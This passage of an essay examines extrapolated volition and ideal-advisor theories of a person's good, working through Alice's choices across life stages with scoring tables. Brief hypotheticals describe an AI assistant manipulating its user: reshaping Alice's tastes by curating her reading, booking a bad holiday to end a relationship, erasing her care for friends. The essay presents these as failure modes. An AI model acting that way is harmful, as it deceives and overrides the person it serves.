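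Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person now, and how firm the steps towards it were. At a short distance, Alice would agree as soon as the assistant explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Distance differs from loss of connectedness, because Alice could keep nearly all her memories and traits and still reach, through years of study, a conclusion that baffles her now.

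All three measures weaken both the case for doing something and the case for holding back, but they weaken the first faster. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, if an extrapolated Alice would probably treasure the novel she wants to burn in her eighties, her assistant would have some reason to delay the burning and much less reason to publish the book.

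Even a delay may be too much for an ordinary helper to impose. Yudkowsky says that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks we should accept that, because we are bad at predicting our friends and too keen to interfere in their lives. He thinks different precautions apply to a superhuman AI. But the relevant ability here is predicting Alice, so an assistant that is superhuman at mathematics could still be in a human helper's position.

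### One person's volition and everyone's

The word "coherent" in the proposal's name refers mainly to combining different people's volitions. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and few strongly object. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people could counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example in which the AI should save people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but should not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them.

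Yudkowsky considers giving each individual their own wish instead, but rejects it as a starting point. People could move from a collective process to an individual one, but not back. The programmers would also have to define "individual" permanently and get it right the first time. He mentions chimpanzees as a hard case, and the stages of a person's life are another. If every human being gets exactly one volition, the programmers have already decided that Alice at 20 and Alice at 60 don't get one each.

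In practice the proposal favours the present stage. Arbital would extrapolate everyone now alive and leave out the dead, partly because the living are an easy group to agree on and the dead can't object. If the living would want to include the dead, the process can add them later. By the same reasoning, when Alice is 60 the AI should start from Alice at 60. Her younger self can't object either, and her younger self's preferences count only if Alice at 60 would want them to.

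### Starting at 20 and starting at 60

The choice of stage matters at three points in an extrapolation. The process starts from some stage's existing wishes and beliefs, uses some stage's ideals to define "the people we wished we were", and takes its verdict from the person who emerges, who may be a stage that Alice never lives through. Yudkowsky says that the extrapolation has to climb from "the foothills of your current self", which makes the present stage both the starting point and the source of the ideals. Arbital similarly ties what is right to the extrapolated volition of a person speaking at a particular time.

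Suppose a relative left Alice enough money for either a voyage round the world or a house near her family. She is now 60, hasn't spent the money, and has an assistant with full records of what she was like at 20. The table subtracts an invented score for the house from one for the voyage, so a positive number favours the voyage.

| Step | Starting from Alice at 20 | Starting from Alice at 60 | Gap |
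|---|---|---|---|
| What she says she wants | +5 | −5 | 10 |
| She knows more | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| She thinks for longer | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| She is more the person she wishes she was | +4 | −3 | 7 |
| She has grown up farther with others | +3 | −4 | 7 |

At 20 she learns how lonely long voyages can be, and at 60 she learns that people her age cope with them better than she had assumed. These facts, along with reflection, remove most of the difference between her preferences at the two ages. The third clause makes them diverge again, because at 20 she wishes she were bolder and at 60 she wishes she were less restless and more dependable. The people she imagines growing up with may also differ, since her friends at 20 were sailors. With other numbers, the two runs could have agreed, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

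An extrapolation that starts from Alice at 20 need not pass through the person she is at 60, because the fifty years of growing up in the model aren't the forty years she actually lived. The modelled Alice would have better information and perhaps different friends, and might never have had the marriage or the illness that taught the real Alice to value being dependable. The AI could predict her actual life instead, but then it would include the effects of every accident and manipulation along the way. Arbital raises this problem about asking an AI what civilisation will think in a thousand years. The AI itself would affect the answer, and by then people might have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains.

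Extrapolating from the same starting self can produce different results. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* notes that someone who eventually reads every book and has every experience may end up with different values depending on the order in which they do so. He gives a similar example from real life, in which you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, and soon you are living in Delaware and reading Seneca.

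The choice of starting stage matters most when the person is very young or very ill. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so extrapolating only what is in it might produce a kind of super-infant. He suggests that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow to 18 before deciding what to become. He has the same worry about people with Alzheimer's disease, who may no longer want what others would call rescue. An AI extrapolating Margo's volition would have to start from either her earlier self or her present one. Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about that choice, and extrapolation doesn't help to make it.

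### Three tests

A designer could judge an extrapolation by asking whether the starting self approves of the procedure, whether the idealised self approves of the result, or whether different starting stages lead to the same result. The table applies these tests to some procedures. Carlsmith discusses the novel and the machine, and Yudkowsky uses the potted plant to show that calling a process "extrapolation" doesn't make it one.

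| Procedure | Alice approves beforehand | The resulting self approves | Same result from 20 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of study and discussion | Probably | Probably | On some questions |
| A novel that turns altruists into egoists | No, if she is an altruist | Yes | Yes, if it works at both ages |
| Time in a machine so blissful that people come to value nothing more | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if it works at both ages |
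| Replace Alice with a potted plant and interpret its waving leaves | No | It has no views | Yes |

Approval by the resulting self is the weakest test. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap", because almost any process that gives people new values will also make them glad it happened. The later Bob would pass this test because he approves of his own conversion.

Requiring the starting self's approval rules out the novel and the potted plant, but Carlsmith finds problems with relying on it. Alice may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to want. If her present view determines which method is right, she can't be wrong about the method, yet she might reasonably change her mind on learning that it would make her give up something she cherishes. Some people would also choose a procedure that fixes their beliefs early and leaves them permanently misinformed.

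It is also unclear whether the starting self should see the result and be able to veto it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea. Alice at 20 might veto a life near her family just because it looks dull. But if nobody checks, a mistake in the procedure goes unnoticed. Yudkowsky discusses a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the outcome and can answer only yes or no. The judge could then stop a disaster without adjusting the result to their own taste.

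Agreement between starting stages is better evidence, particularly about what to avoid. Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. But stages can agree because the same process overwrote all of them, as in the potted plant example. Carlsmith worries about an idea so infectious that every version of him would adopt it on the way to full information. It therefore seems best to combine two of the tests and look for agreement only among procedures that Alice at 20 and Alice at 60 would each accept beforehand.

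### When the results disagree

Yudkowsky says that when people's future decisions aren't predictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. He allows the programmers to try a few reasonable versions of the procedure, but forbids them to force an answer if people's volitions don't agree.

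In both runs, Alice would want her money kept safe, so the assistant can invest it carefully and leave the choice between voyage and house to her. But if she can't realistically sail after 65, an assistant that waits until she is 70 has chosen the house for her. It would do better to tell her at 60 that the voyage will soon be out of reach and that her younger self would have wanted it. Paul and Sunstein's point about life-changing choices also applies here, since there may be no single answer to find.

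Sometimes the AI has to choose. Arbital's example is two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You should look for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, you should look for a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and then flip a coin to decide who gets their way. A modest house by the sea with a small boat might be that sort of compromise for the two Alices.

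*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a more elaborate procedure for one person, Alice. The AI would model many versions of her, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and seat some of them in a parliament where they vote and trade. This gives every stage a voice, but someone has to decide how to allocate the seats. If there were one version for each year of age from 20 to 60, and Alice changed her mind at 30, her later view would hold 31 of the 41 seats. If most of her possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could give insane versions of her a majority.

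Such a parliament also needs a rule for what happens when its members can't agree. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a danger in letting a randomly chosen member decide everything in that case. Cederborg's point was about groups of people, but it would also apply to someone who hates herself in one of her possible futures. Suppose 99 of Alice's 100 selves agree on a life worth 1 to each of them, while the last would choose a life worth −100 to each of the others. Without a deal, each of the 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would prefer a deal worth 0 to them, so the hostile self could demand almost everything.

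### Advisers with full information

Philosophers had developed similar ideas as theories of what is good for one person. In a simple version, something is good for Alice if she would want it when fully informed. But if Alice wants to see a film, looking up the starting time is good for her, even though a fully informed Alice would already know the time and wouldn't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his view, Alice's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

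Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach unworkable. One of his objections, as *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains, is that a person's outlook changes, so Alice has a different adviser at each time, and these advisers may disagree. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing their views against each other. This is the problem of the starting stage again, and the parliament is meant to solve it.

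Sobel also argues that no single adviser could take in all the relevant experience. Some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one changes how you experience the next. Suppose the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting another, and gets all the memories back at the end. Even if this process didn't drive the adviser mad, remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the adviser still couldn't compare the lives properly.

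Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains that you can try liquorice ice cream and then peach without becoming a different person, but someone choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

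In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky answers Sobel by denying that the adviser should live every life. He says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but that this is no reason to give him any now. He wants a person's possible experiences to be judged by their present values, which would also determine how much weight to give to desires they don't yet have. This handles the heroin case well, but it makes the outcome depend even more on the starting stage. For example, someone who doesn't want children would judge the love they would feel for an adopted child by the values they hold before adopting.

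Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser used to a perfect existence might think Alice's ordinary life so poor that she would be better off dead, much as people might feel about their own lives after severe brain damage. Yudkowsky replies that this mistake comes from measuring losses against one's own position. If the adviser's life is worth 100, Alice's is worth 10 and being dead is worth 0, her life looks like a loss of 90 to the adviser but is a gain of 10 compared with death, so an adviser that compared outcomes directly wouldn't tell her to die.

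Many of these objections are stronger against extrapolation as a definition of a person's good than as a method for estimating it. If Alice's good is simply whatever her adviser recommends, every strange recommendation counts against the theory. An AI that uses extrapolation to estimate what would be good for her needs only to do better than the alternatives, and it can ignore an estimate that looks absurd.

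### An adviser too unlike the person

The other half of Rosati's argument concerns authority. Norlin explains that, for Rosati, what is good for us has to connect with what we care about. An adviser would need empathy to understand how Alice's blunt remarks hurt her friends. If Alice has no empathy, she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would care that a chocolate-loving version of them wants them to order the chocolate pie.

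Carlsmith takes this worry further. A being that knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe tells him that the patterns are somewhat like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe insists that this would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has become an alien. We wouldn't ask a galaxy-sized version of a dog whether to put the dog down, and it isn't obvious why people are different.

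It is also unclear why idealised wishes should have authority. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealising a person with repairing a watch. We change the battery because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If nothing is good for Alice independently of what she wants, improving her wants cannot make them more accurate. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. Ice cream tasters cleanse their palates to find out which flavour they really prefer, even though no flavour is the correct one to prefer.

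Sobel's answer supports "knew more" and probably "thought faster". It doesn't obviously support making Alice bolder at 20 or more dependable at 60, since that changes who is judging and may add nothing to what she knows about voyages or houses. Carlsmith similarly complains that people accept idealisation because they picture simple factual mistakes, such as caring for a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, and then use it for much more than correcting such mistakes.

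There are several ways to keep an adviser close enough to a person to have some authority. Norlin suggests limiting its knowledge to what the person could actually come to know. Two other works, judging by their abstracts, take similar approaches. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what an informed self could reasonably want for a person depends on what it could reliably convey to them, which would rule out Yudkowsky's long-distance volitions. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by treating people's ideals as part of what already motivates them. If Alice lacks empathy but wishes she had it, an empathetic adviser can appeal to that wish.

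A comment on Carlsmith's essay proposes another approach, a series of small idealisations in which each version of a person chooses the next. But the first version might not approve of the last, because a chain of small steps can join two selves who have little in common, as with Parfit's continuity. Alice might be horrified by the final version of herself even though she approved of the first step and every later version approved of the next.

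Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self automatically binds the actual one. A friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. Carlsmith often consults an imaginary ghost of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time but isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. He trusts imagined advisers less as they become stranger, and how far to follow them becomes something he decides rather than discovers.

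That seems right about advice, and it suits an assistant that talks to its user. The assistant could tell Alice what she would probably want if she knew more, explain why, and let her decide. But Carlsmith's answer leaves the choice to whichever Alice is present, so she may follow different advisers at 20 and at 60. It also requires her to keep thinking for herself. Yudkowsky warns that people who always ask their extrapolated volition what to do might one day get the answer that asking is the only method they know.

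### Conflicting parts of one self

Choosing a starting stage still doesn't give an AI a single set of wishes, because people have conflicting wishes even at a single moment. *The self-unalignment problem* uses a simple model in which a person has parts with different goals, one shared picture of the world, and some process that turns what the parts want into action. In this model, "what Alice wants" could mean what the process produces, what the parts want, or what a better process would produce.

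Each reading can go wrong. Suppose Alice asks for help to be more productive at work. An AI that serves only the request might make her stop caring about her friends, her family and art, because they take up her attention. Now suppose she asks for a holiday plan for herself and her partner. An AI that serves her parts might simulate years of her inner debates and conclude that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone. It might then book somewhere horrible to make them break up.

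Extrapolation is supposed to resolve conflicts between a person's parts, but the result depends on which parts grow. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that nobody knows how the parts would change if an AI gave them more time and computing power, and that some values are much easier to compute than others. Appealing to what people want to want doesn't settle the result either, because there may be many stable combinations of wants and higher-order wants. The post calls coherent extrapolated volition "barking up the right tree" but too vague to turn into code or a training objective.

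Arbital gives an example of such a conflict. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could let them choose among all three at once, give them the one they would enjoy most, explain the inconsistency and ask again, or only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous and let them pick. All of these seem helpful, but they can lead to different pizzas. Explaining the inconsistency is closest to extrapolation, but the person's answer may depend on how the AI explains it.

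Kanwal and Tran's limit on inner conflict wouldn't protect the parts by itself. In the productivity example, an AI could meet that limit by removing Alice's interest in her friends, so their limit on influence would have to prevent this. A person with no inner conflict may also have lost something worth keeping. Extrapolation carries the same risk when it treats every inconsistency as a mistake to correct.

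Bargaining between the parts could avoid overriding any of them, but it can favour a part for the wrong reason. *The self-unalignment problem* cites a theorem by Critch about parties who hold different beliefs. If they agree on a policy that no other policy could improve on for all of them, it tends over time to favour whichever party better predicts what the AI observes. Suppose a cautious part of Alice and an adventurous part begin with equal weight, and after each event the AI multiplies each part's weight by the probability that part had given to the event. If the cautious part gives 0.6 each time and the adventurous part gives 0.5, the cautious part has about 97 per cent of the weight after twenty events. It gains this weight by forecasting better, regardless of how much Alice cares about adventure. An AI that combined Alice at 20 with Alice at 60 in this way would probably favour the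 older one, who has had forty more years to learn how the world works.

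## One decision worked through under each rule

Alice is 30 and asks her assistant to help her choose a way of life. Under plan A, she joins a touring theatre company. Under plan B, she teaches drama at a school and acts in the holidays. Under plan C, she buys a bare hillside in a valley where she knows nobody and plants an orchard. She could also stay in her office job.

| Option | Alice at 30 | Alice at 50 | Alice at 70 |
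|---|---|---|---|
| A: touring | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| B: teaching | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: orchard | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At 30 she loves acting and new places, so touring would suit her almost perfectly, while the orchard would mean years of lonely digging. By 50 she is tired of living out of a suitcase, and the trees would be starting to make money. At 70 she wants a home, old friends and something she has built, all of which the orchard would give her. Touring would leave her with good stories, but she would be living in a rented room.

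A change like this is plausible. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which people's personalities shift during adulthood towards more self-control and longer-term thinking. But those are averages, so the assistant can't conclude from them that this particular woman will tire of touring. It could let her talk to simulated versions of herself at 50 and 70, but it would have to voice them carefully, because *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) reports that AI-generated future selves influence people's decisions.

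Suppose for now that the assistant knows the scores and that they are comparable. Zero means that Alice gets nothing she wants at that age, and a point is the same amount of satisfaction at every age. Each score covers the next twenty years, so she lives to 90. Her values change in the same way whichever plan she picks.

### What each rule chooses

| Rule | A | B | C | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
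| Plain sum | 15 | 15 | 17 | 12 | C |
| Priority weighting, whole person | 3.87 | 3.87 | 4.12 | 3.46 | C |
| Priority weighting, stage by stage | 6.16 | 6.71 | 6.61 | 6.00 | B |
| Present interests at 30 | 12.1 | 8 | 5 | 6.4 | A |
| Present interests at 70, if every plan is still open | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 | C |
| No self below inaction | Fails at 70 | Passes | Fails at 30 | Baseline | B |
| Extrapolated from 30, present ideals essential | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | A |
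| Extrapolated from 30, present ideals not essential | 15 | 15 | 17 | 12 | C |

The plain sum ranks C first, two points ahead of A. C scores lower than A for Alice at 30 and higher by the same amount at 70, so the two-point lead comes from Alice at 50. Whole-person priority takes the square root of each total, which can't change the order.

If the AI adds up the square roots of the stage scores, so that gains count for more at bad times, it favours B, because A and C each contain a stage that scores only 1. B's lead over C is small. If the designer used a slightly gentler curve, raising each score to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5, C would beat B by 7.91 to 7.88.

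When Alice is 30, her links to herself at 30, 50 and 70 have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the present-interests rule gives plan A a score of 10 + 2 + 0.1 = 12.1. Plan C scores 5, which is worse than doing nothing. When she is 50, the weights for 50 and 70 are 1 and 0.5, and the same rule scores C at 11, B at 7.5 and A at 4.5. So the assistant would choose the tour (plan A) when she is 30, but twenty years later the rule would favor the orchard (plan C), which nobody planted. Her score of 1 at 70 under plan A represents a dull old age rather than a painful one. McMahan thinks weak links do less to reduce our reasons to prevent suffering, so a painful old age could count for much more.

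Under the rule that no self may do worse than if the AI did nothing, A fails because Alice at 70 would do worse, and C fails because Alice at 30 would. Doing nothing trivially passes, but every self prefers B to doing nothing.

No set of weights makes B the best option on a weighted average, the method Pettigrew recommends. Averaging each self's scores for A and C gives 5.5, 5 and 5.5, and each of these is at least as high as that self's score for B. So under any weights, A or C scores at least as well as B, and checking the one possible tie shows that B doesn't come first there either. A designer who thinks B is obviously the reasonable choice has to reject weighted averages or doubt the scores.

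### What the informed self at 30 would want

To extrapolate from Alice at 30, the assistant can tell her everything about both lives, including how much she would love the orchard at 70. She still has to decide how much that future satisfaction matters to her now.

If she regards her present ideals as essential to who she is, as Parfit's young Russian did, she will choose A, because she won't count it as success if a woman who has lost interest in the theatre is happy among apple trees. If she instead regards touring as something she happens to love at 30, with no more authority than what she will love later, she will count all three scores equally and choose C.

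Under intermediate rules, she counts later satisfaction at a fraction v of its full value, so A scores 10 + 5v and C scores 1 + 16v. The scores are equal when v is 9/11, or about 0.82. She chooses A when v is lower than that and C when it is higher.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a desire enters someone's extrapolated volition only if they would want it to, so Alice's love of touring counts only if she would want it to. This returns the decision to Alice at 30. If she hasn't decided what sort of person she wants to be, her volition is unpredictable on this point, and Yudkowsky warns that such uncertainty can spread to hundreds or millions of other decisions.

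### Reshaping Alice at 70

Now suppose Alice goes on tour and the assistant can influence her between 50 and 70. It chooses what she reads, reminds her to ring old colleagues, and mentions people who settled down and regretted it. By 70 she adores the life she has led and scores A at 10, though she has the same rented room and no more savings.

A's sum rises from 15 to 24, ahead of C's 17. Priority weighting by stage now also favours A, with 8.32 to B's 6.71. If the assistant could raise every score from age 50 onwards to 10, A would total 30, B 25, doing nothing 24 and C 21. This order matches Alice's ranking at age 30, because her scores at that age would be the only ones the assistant hadn't changed.

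Alice at 70 approves of all this. Alice at 30 might approve too, since the assistant keeps her loyal to what she loves at that age. A rule that requires approval before and after could therefore miss the problem if "before" means at 30. Alice at 50 prefers the orchard by 6 to 4, so the assistant would need to ask her before it starts.

Pettigrew explains why being glad afterwards is weak evidence. In one of his examples, you choose between a bleak novel and a frothy one. Whichever you read, you will prefer it to the other, but the bleak one will leave you miserable and the frothy one will cheer you up. So you should compare how satisfied you would be after each, and ignore that you would be glad either way. By that test, the reshaped Alice scores her touring life at 10, the same score the Alice who planted an orchard would give hers. The reshaping gets A chosen by removing her complaint about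 it, but leaves her no more satisfied than the orchard would have.

Pettigrew also raises what he calls the Stoic objection to weighting all selves equally. Suppose a person's past and present selves each score life in an oppressive society at 1. The person could campaign for modest reforms, which their past, present and future selves would each score at 3, for a total of 9. Or they could learn to like the oppression, so that their future self scores it at 8. That gives 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, so under equal weights they should give up campaigning. Pettigrew finds this advice intolerable, and suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values.

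That suggestion helps in cases where people sell out, but it makes Alice's case worse. Left alone, she would have grown away from the values she held at 30. The reshaped Alice still shares those values, at least about touring, so she gets more weight than the Alice who would have developed without interference.

The no-self-worse-off rule still forbids plan A. Carroll and colleagues apply it to every self the person could become, including the 70-year-old whom the assistant would have left alone. She scores touring at 1 and doing nothing at 4. The rule also applies to the reshaped woman. If she has come to despise teaching even more than office work, it forbids plan B too, and the assistant may end up doing nothing.

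One could object that the uninfluenced 70-year-old shouldn't count, because she will never exist. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that prudence should ignore the attitude you would have taken to a life if you hadn't lived it. If the assistant reshapes Alice, nobody ever lives through her old age on tour and scores it at 1. The principle is attractive for someone deciding whether to marry, who has to live with the preferences that follow. It is much less attractive for an assistant, which could avoid any objection by influencing people so that they never come to hold it.

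### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest as they were. The assistant does no reshaping in any row. Merged stages get the average of their scores, and the calculation weights them by length.

| Change | Plain sum | Priority by stage | Present interests at 30 | No self below inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | B | A | B |
| Alice dies at 80 | A | A | A | B |
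| Her scores at 70 are half as large | A | B | A | B |
| Every score is 1 point higher | C | C | A | B |
| The selves at 30 and 50 merge | C | C | A | B |
| The selves at 50 and 70 merge | C | B | A | B |
| Plan C has an even chance of scoring only 4 at 70 | A or B | B | A | B |
| Touring itself teaches her to like it, so A scores 6 at 70 | A | A | A | B |
| Her office job gets worse, scoring 4, 3 and 1 | C | B | A | A or B |

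The plain sum picks C only if Alice lives past about 85, because before then she hasn't had enough years among the grown trees to make up for the early years. The result also depends on the size of a point at 70, which is the hardest thing for the assistant to measure. If her choices showed only how each self ranks the four options, B and C would tie for first under the Borda count, with six points each.

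Priority weighting by stage is also sensitive to other changes. Adding a point to every score doesn't change any of Alice's preferences, but it moves C ahead of B, 7.38 to 7.35. Merging her first two stages also puts C ahead, because twenty hard years and twenty fairly good ones become forty mediocre ones. If all three stages are merged into one, every rule in this table chooses C, so these rules disagree because her life is divided into stages.

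The weights are invented, but the choice of A at 30 doesn't depend much on their exact values. A stays ahead of C until the weights for 50 and 70 reach about 0.9 and 0.8, and few people expect to change that little in forty years. This holds only for Alice at 30, since by 50 the rule no longer chooses A.

The two rules that agreed on C can disagree when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the orchard might fail, and that Alice at 70 would score it at 4 if it did. The plain sum still picks C if the chance of success is above 67 per cent. Whole-person priority, applied to each possible lifetime total, requires a chance above 69 per cent, because it gives more weight to the lives that turn out badly.

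Uncertainty can also undermine the no-self-worse-off rule, which Carroll and colleagues state in terms of expected totals. Suppose the assistant can toss a coin to choose between A and C. Alice can then expect 5.5 at 30, 5 at 50 and 5.5 at 70. Every self does better than under inaction, and none does worse than under B, so the rule ranks the coin toss above B. Yet whichever way the coin lands, Alice ends up with 1 at either 30 or 70. A designer could instead require that no self falls below inaction in any outcome. But then even a small chance that teaching would score 3 at some age would rule out B and leave Alice in her office.

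The row in which touring changes her tastes is the most realistic and the most awkward. Pettigrew cites evidence that training as a police officer changes people's values, and that the job doesn't just attract people who were going to change anyway. If touring does the same for Alice, A beats C on the plain sum whenever she scores touring above 3 at 70. The no-self-worse-off rule excludes this, just as it excluded the reshaping, because an Alice who stayed at home would still score touring at 1. As with Diana and Bob, the scores alone don't show whether Alice grew to love her work or her assistant talked her into it.

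The rule also depends heavily on what would happen if the assistant did nothing. If her office job would slowly become miserable, both A and B pass, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. If the job would improve to 6 at every age, all three plans fail.

Before choosing among the rules, the assistant could look for a better plan. Alice might tour until she is 50 and pay a local grower to plant and tend the orchard in the meantime. Suppose the expense lowers her score at 30 from 10 to 9, and from 50 onwards she has the life she would have had under plan C. Her scores are 9, 6 and 10. The plan totals 25, scores 8.61 on priority by stage and 13 on her present interests at 30, and leaves every self much better off than inaction would, so all of those rules choose it. Alice would still prefer plan A, by one point, only if she judged everything by her ideals at 30.
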